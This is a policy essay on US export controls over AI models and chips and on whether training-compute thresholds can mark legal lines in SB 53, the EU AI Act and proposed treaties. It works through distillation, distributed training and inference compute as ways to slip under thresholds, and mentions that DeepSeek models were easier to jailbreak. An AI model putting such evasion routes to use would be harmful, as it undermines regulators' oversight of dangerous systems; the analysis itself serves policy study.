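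All this supports controlling dangerous answers, and probably cutting off dangerous customers. To justify excluding every foreigner from every answer, the government has to show that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable for any narrower restriction to have worked. It hasn't shown that in public, and Anthropic says the department's own testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Rozenshtein therefore seems about right that the authority was plausible for weights, arguable for some answers and doubtful for access itself.

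Other statutes don't obviously fill the gap. The Treasury can impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and its Russian sanctions already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the use of that Act to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable's answers fall into that category. The export law has no such exception, but it mainly covers things that change hands.

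Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency power of great economic and political importance. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. A court could well have used the same doctrine to strike down an order that turned off a product with hundreds of millions of users.

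### Chips that stay abroad and the people who rent them

In November the department dealt much more carefully with a different kind of remote access. American rules already required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country and train a model on them over the internet, because the cloud opinions treated the rental as a service. A rule from January 2026 had begun to address this. According to the Federal Register notice, it required Chinese buyers of certain licensed chips to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

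The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies the licence requirement to chips rather than treating computer rental as an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of such a company. If a data centre starts supplying such a customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator may also need a licence. The rule gave data centres that already had these customers 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

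The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit is about

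$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{990 \times 16} \approx 760 \text{ chips.}$$

At the speed assumed in the earlier example of a training run, 760 chips would need more than ten years to complete $10^{26}$ operations. A Chinese developer that stays below the limit can therefore train modest models on rented chips, but not the largest ones.

| What happens | Does the new rental rule require a licence? |
|---|---|
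| A seller ships 1,000 H100s to a Norwegian data centre that will rent them all to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| The data centre already has the chips and later rents them all to that developer | Yes |
| A Chinese shopping site rents the chips only to recommend products | No, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems |
| The Chinese developer asks an American chatbot a question | No |

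A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them, because officials think smugglers are more likely to divert chips from those countries. American companies are exempt if they file reports.

Under the new rental rule, a provider mainly needs facts that a data centre can find out: who the customer is, who owns the customer and how many chips they are renting. The exemption for recommender systems is the weak point, because it requires the provider to find out what the chips are doing. The party that requested the 2009 opinion told officials that a cloud provider can't see what its customers are running, so a developer could say it was recommending videos while it trained something else.

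The rule also seems to leave out chips in the United States, since a chip that goes from a factory in Arizona to a data centre in Virginia has not been exported. If a Chinese company rented chips there and used them remotely, there would be no export for the condition to apply to. Closing that gap would probably take a law like the Remote Access Security Act. Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing the old position on cloud computing without overturning it. If that is right, the June letter's idea that using a computer remotely can itself be an export remains untested.

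The same document formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, so model weights no longer have their own entry on the control list.

### Power without a statute that names the act

The June order had its effect within hours, although its legal authority was doubtful. Anthropic publicly disagreed with it but obeyed, because refusing would have risked criminal penalties while a court decided the matter. By the time a customer's suit could have produced a ruling, the government had what it wanted and no dispute remained for the court to decide.

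Other companies noticed, as officials intended. A congressman asked Kessler how he could make the next laboratory cooperate with the voluntary reviews in the president's June executive order. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited the initial release of its next model to approved partners at the government's request. In September, Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

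Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that the withdrawal letter contains no criteria for reinstating the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm represented Legion, so it isn't neutral, but its description matches what others who saw the letter reported. Even the encryption rules that Judge Fletcher found unconstitutional in *Bernstein* were published. The November chip rule also gives far more guidance than the letter. It took effect before the public could comment, but anyone can read it, count their chips and work out whether they need a licence.

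The best argument for acting by private letter is speed. If a model could help a hostile state attack power stations, a year spent drafting a rule would be too long. Rasser accepts this and proposes that Congress create a limited emergency power. An independent agency could review a claimed danger within 72 hours and order a temporary fix, but would have to issue a written decision within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay on the government, and companies could go to court. Anthropic also says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a clear statute. Rasser's timetable looks ambitious, since the agency doesn't exist and he says the office he would build it on has roughly 30 staff.

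Such a statute could also regulate the right act. Lutnick had only an export law to work with, so his order had to target foreigners. The order allowed every American to keep using Fable, and it stopped everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A criminal in Ohio who knew how to get round the safeguards would have been as dangerous as one in Toronto, but would not have needed a licence.

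## Whether computing power can mark the legal line

Lutnick's order could name two models because they already existed, but a law on training has to cover models that nobody has built yet. It also has to leave alone the students, weather forecasters and accountants who do large amounts of harmless arithmetic. Legislators in America and Europe have mostly tried to draw this line at a set number of computing operations.

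### Why legislators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several reasons to base a legal threshold on the amount of computation used in training. A developer can estimate this amount cheaply before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without learning the developer's secrets. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Finally, it has some connection with danger, because a model's prediction errors fall fairly steadily as developers use more computation in training, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Models that make fewer errors can usually do more, including more harm.

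California wrote similar considerations into SB 53. The California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider how far in advance developers can tell whether the law applies to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The usual estimate of training computation is

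$$C = 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. To process one token, the program does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations per weight per token. A model with a trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens therefore needs

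$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 1.6 \times 10^{13} = 9.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations.}$$

That is just under SB 53's threshold of $10^{26}$ and nearly ten times the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

A developer can also count from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of models, uses this method and includes 32 chips that only scored the models' answers during reinforcement learning. The two methods may give slightly different totals. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model thought its chips had averaged 42 per cent of peak speed when the true figure was 40, it would get $1.008 \times 10^{26}$ and wrongly conclude that it had crossed California's line.

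The European Commission prefers a single number because it avoids separate limits for a model's size and its data, though it calls the number an "imperfect proxy". Its guidelines also use a lower threshold, $10^{23}$ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Training a model with a billion parameters on the same 16 trillion tokens would take about that many. To qualify, a model must normally also generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather does not qualify, even if its training took $10^{24}$ operations. As under SB 1047, only operations that train a model count.

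### What goes into the count

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model spends another $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations on reinforcement learning, bringing the total to $1.01 \times 10^{26}$. SB 53 covers the model from then on, because its count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller set of chosen data. It would have been unclear whether Biden's order covered the model.

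Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Their reasons are that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much computation, that the scaling laws describe the main run, and that other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. The first reason is weaker now. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed reinforcement learning using about as much computation as the main run.

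Counting every adjustment would create a different problem, because a small company that fine-tunes someone else's published model could take on the same duties as a large developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the trillion-parameter model, that threshold is $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

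Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended a line of 15 per cent for the United States. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference to a model's general ability. They took this to be a 2 per cent fall in its prediction error, and a published scaling law then gives

$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144,$$

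or 14.4 per cent more computation, which they rounded up. This is a sensible way to tell disguised retraining from ordinary adjustment. It is much less useful for a single dangerous skill. They themselves cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks for between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the original computation.

Distillation causes more trouble. Suppose the trillion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter per token, and the developer uses them, along with nine trillion others, to train a model a tenth of the size:

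$$\underbrace{2 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{12}}_{\text{writing the text}} + \underbrace{6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13}}_{\text{training the student}} = 8 \times 10^{24}.$$

The small model, or student, is under the European threshold, although it learned from a teacher far above it. Harned adds in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a company could keep the teacher out of Europe and sell only the student there. He doubts that this would always work, since the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by its measured abilities.

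| What the developer does | Biden's order | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model after the main run | Unclear | Counts only if the model was already over $10^{26}$ | Counts | Counts |
| Trains a student on a larger model's answers | Not addressed | Possibly covered if the larger model was over the line | Not mentioned | Writing the answers counts, but apparently not the teacher's training |
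| Spends more computation on each answer | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an earlier model in this way can save up to about 90 per cent of the computation, although the saving was 60 per cent in one experiment they chart. A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding fresh weights, which saves between 20 and 76 per cent. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the law either cover every student model whose teacher was over the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for students. The first option is easier to justify, but much of the text on the web now comes from large models, so a statute would have to define how much of that text a model can train on before it counts as a student.

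### Large counts and dangerous models

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She thinks the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast.

DeepSeek's models were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that US government testers found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This shows that counting operations can't detect missing safeguards, though it doesn't show that the models were as dangerous as larger ones, since safeguards matter less when a model can do less harm without them.

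Abilities can also appear suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Some researchers think such jumps appear partly because tests give no credit for nearly right answers. Either way, nobody can use the formula to predict how many operations it will take for a model to learn to break into a server.

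Biden's officials seem to have known that a single threshold wouldn't suit every danger. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, their order set the threshold at $10^{23}$ operations, a thousand times lower than the general one.

Still, the models involved in the known break-ins of 2026 came from a few of the largest developers, as supporters of thresholds would expect. This is only rough support, because the public doesn't know how much computation went into most of those models. It suggests that measuring computation can identify the companies worth watching, even if it is a poor way to rank their models.

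### Cheaper training

Better algorithms steadily reduce the computation that a given ability requires. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an estimate that the main training run becomes three times as efficient every year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that equates algorithmic progress with doubling the computing budget every nine months. At those rates, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take $10^{25}$ in two to two and a half years, so a model with that ability will fall below a threshold fixed at $10^{26}$.

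The largest runs have also grown. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models over $10^{25}$ at the end of 2024 and none known to be over $10^{26}$. By late 2026 David Sacks put the leading models at roughly $10^{27}$, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He was objecting to a bill drafted by Anthropic with a threshold of $10^{25}$. In October he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

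Sacks has a point about the number, because at the speed and rent assumed earlier for a training run, $10^{25}$ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover only developers that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the bill keeps that condition, it would not cover most start-ups.

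So the same threshold can miss dangerous models while covering more developers than it should. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it isn't obvious whether regulators should raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while reasons to raise it include cheaper chips and evidence that models near the threshold are harmless. California at least requires a yearly review of the threshold, though the department can only recommend a change.

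### Computation after training

A developer can improve a trained model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per answer can replace about 100 times as much training, so a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations could perform like one trained with $10^{26}$. In mathematics and programming, they estimate that the effect continues further, and 100,000 to 1 million times the computation per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. They warn that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure how much training this extra computation can replace.

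*Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing thresholds and finds that none imposes a legal duty for inference. This gap may matter little for a public chatbot, because no company wants to pay a thousand times as much for every answer. It matters more for a cyber attack, where the attacker pays for one long attempt and needs to succeed only once.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the count. But the conversion rate depends on the task, and the developer may not know which tasks its customers will use the model for. A limit on total inference would be even worse, because a harmless service with many users, such as a popular recipe assistant, would exceed it before a lone hacker working patiently would.

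### Training in many places

A developer could also hide a large run by dividing it among many small sites. In an ordinary cluster, chips constantly exchange results over fast links. A newer method called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes, so the sites can use ordinary broadband connections.

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modelled a developer who limits each site to the computing power of 16 H100 chips and trains for up to two years.

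| Operations performed, after losses from slow connections | Sites | Cost of hardware | Operations that would give an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 2 | $1.6 million | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $10^{25}$ | 34 | $31 million | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $10^{26}$ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

The last column makes the result less alarming for the largest training runs. A small site can't hold a large model, so the developer has to overtrain a smaller one. As a result, $10^{26}$ operations spread across small sites produce a model about as good as one trained with a fifth as many operations in one place. Rahman thinks this adjustment is too large when the overtraining is mild, but in the $10^{26}$ case the overtraining is 51-fold.

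The figures also go well beyond any published run of this kind. The largest, Covenant-72B, used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Some of the efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extends them to as many as 250 times that number. Rahman considers the finding that such runs can cross the thresholds robust, but not the exact figures for the largest runs.

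Operations count under SB 53 and the AI Act wherever they happen, so a developer that splits a run in this way has the same duties but is harder to catch. The cost of splitting also makes it a strange way to avoid SB 53, whose penalties are at most $1 million per violation. Rahman agrees that the cost is unattractive today but expects that to change if developers face tighter rules.

Rahman favours finding hidden runs by tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting sites at short notice, but rejects limits on internet speed. Hundreds of secret sites would need many staff, any of whom might reveal them. Requiring registration of any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory would also raise the cost of a hidden $10^{25}$ run by about half, because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed.

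### Other places to draw the line

Tested capabilities are the most obvious alternative, because they are much closer to what legislators worry about. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer couldn't know at the start of a training run whether the law applied. Results also depend on how hard the testers try and which tools they give the model. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler consider capability tests a poor first filter, though a better measure of risk than computation. Anthropic's framework says a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

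Money is easier to measure. In 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules for companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with research or capital spending of around $1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. A financial test alone could cover a large company whose models are harmless and miss a small laboratory with a dangerous one. SB 53 uses money only as a second test, applying its heavier duties to developers that cross $10^{26}$ operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. National Law Review notes that affiliates' revenue counts, so a company can't avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

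Inspectors can use a rule on cluster size to decide where to look, but not to learn what the chips are doing. Biden's order required owners to report clusters that could perform $10^{20}$ operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would have been exempt, though it could finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations in two months.

| What the law measures | Legal certainty | Ease of evasion | Risk of catching harmless work |
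|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | High, except near the line and for reused models | Moderate, through distillation or longer inference | Moderate, since some large models are harmless |
| Tested capabilities | Low before training, better afterwards | Moderate, through weak or incomplete tests | Low if the tests are good |
| Revenue or spending | High | Hard for an established company, easy for a new one | High for large companies with harmless models |
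| Size of cluster | High | Easy, by splitting the chips among sites | High, since scientists use large clusters too |
| Named models | Very high | Easy, by training a successor | Low if officials choose well |

A list of named models is the most certain test but the least able to cover future models. Officials can act quickly with one, as the June order showed, but somebody has to update it whenever a developer releases a new version. It also invites the complaint that the government is picking on one company, which would be serious if a court regarded models as speech.

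Counting operations is the best first step, mainly because the other measures a developer can check in advance have even less to do with the model. But that doesn't mean the count should decide what happens next.

### Thresholds that forbid

Heim and Koessler want a threshold to select models for closer examination, and the results of that examination to determine which precautions a developer must take. The laws in force mostly work this way. The European threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. Anthropic's draft bill would reportedly separate the two steps more clearly. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring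 more than 50 people.

Several proposed treaties would instead use the count to prohibit training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four that give specific numbers, with limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. The lowest limit is in the treaty proposed by Scher, a colleague of Rahman's. It sets the ban at $10^{24}$ operations for training runs and $10^{23}$ for fine-tuning, with monitoring from $10^{22}$ upwards. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

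This limit is far below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train and would have been illegal under it. The trillion-parameter model would exceed the limit 96 times over.

*The Closing Window* (2026) identifies two conditions that a limit on training has to meet: dangerous models must need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and models below the limit must not be dangerous. Rahman's results put the first in doubt, since a developer could break the $10^{24}$ limit with two small sites and $1.6 million of hardware. The second would become harder to meet over time. Rahman assumes that algorithms would still improve by 50 per cent a year under the treaty, despite its restrictions on research. If so, within six years $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what $10^{25}$ achieve now, and governments would have to lower the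 limit again or accept more capable models.

Wrongly catching a harmless model is also more serious when the threshold triggers a ban. If a company trains a harmless model just above SB 53's line, it has to publish some documents. Under a ban, it can't train the model at all, so it can't test the model to show that it's harmless. Supporters of the treaty accept this because they think that allowing even one dangerous model could kill everyone.

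In an American court, the ban would still depend mainly on whether judges saw training as conduct or speech. If they saw it as speech, a treaty wouldn't help the government, because a treaty can't override the First Amendment.
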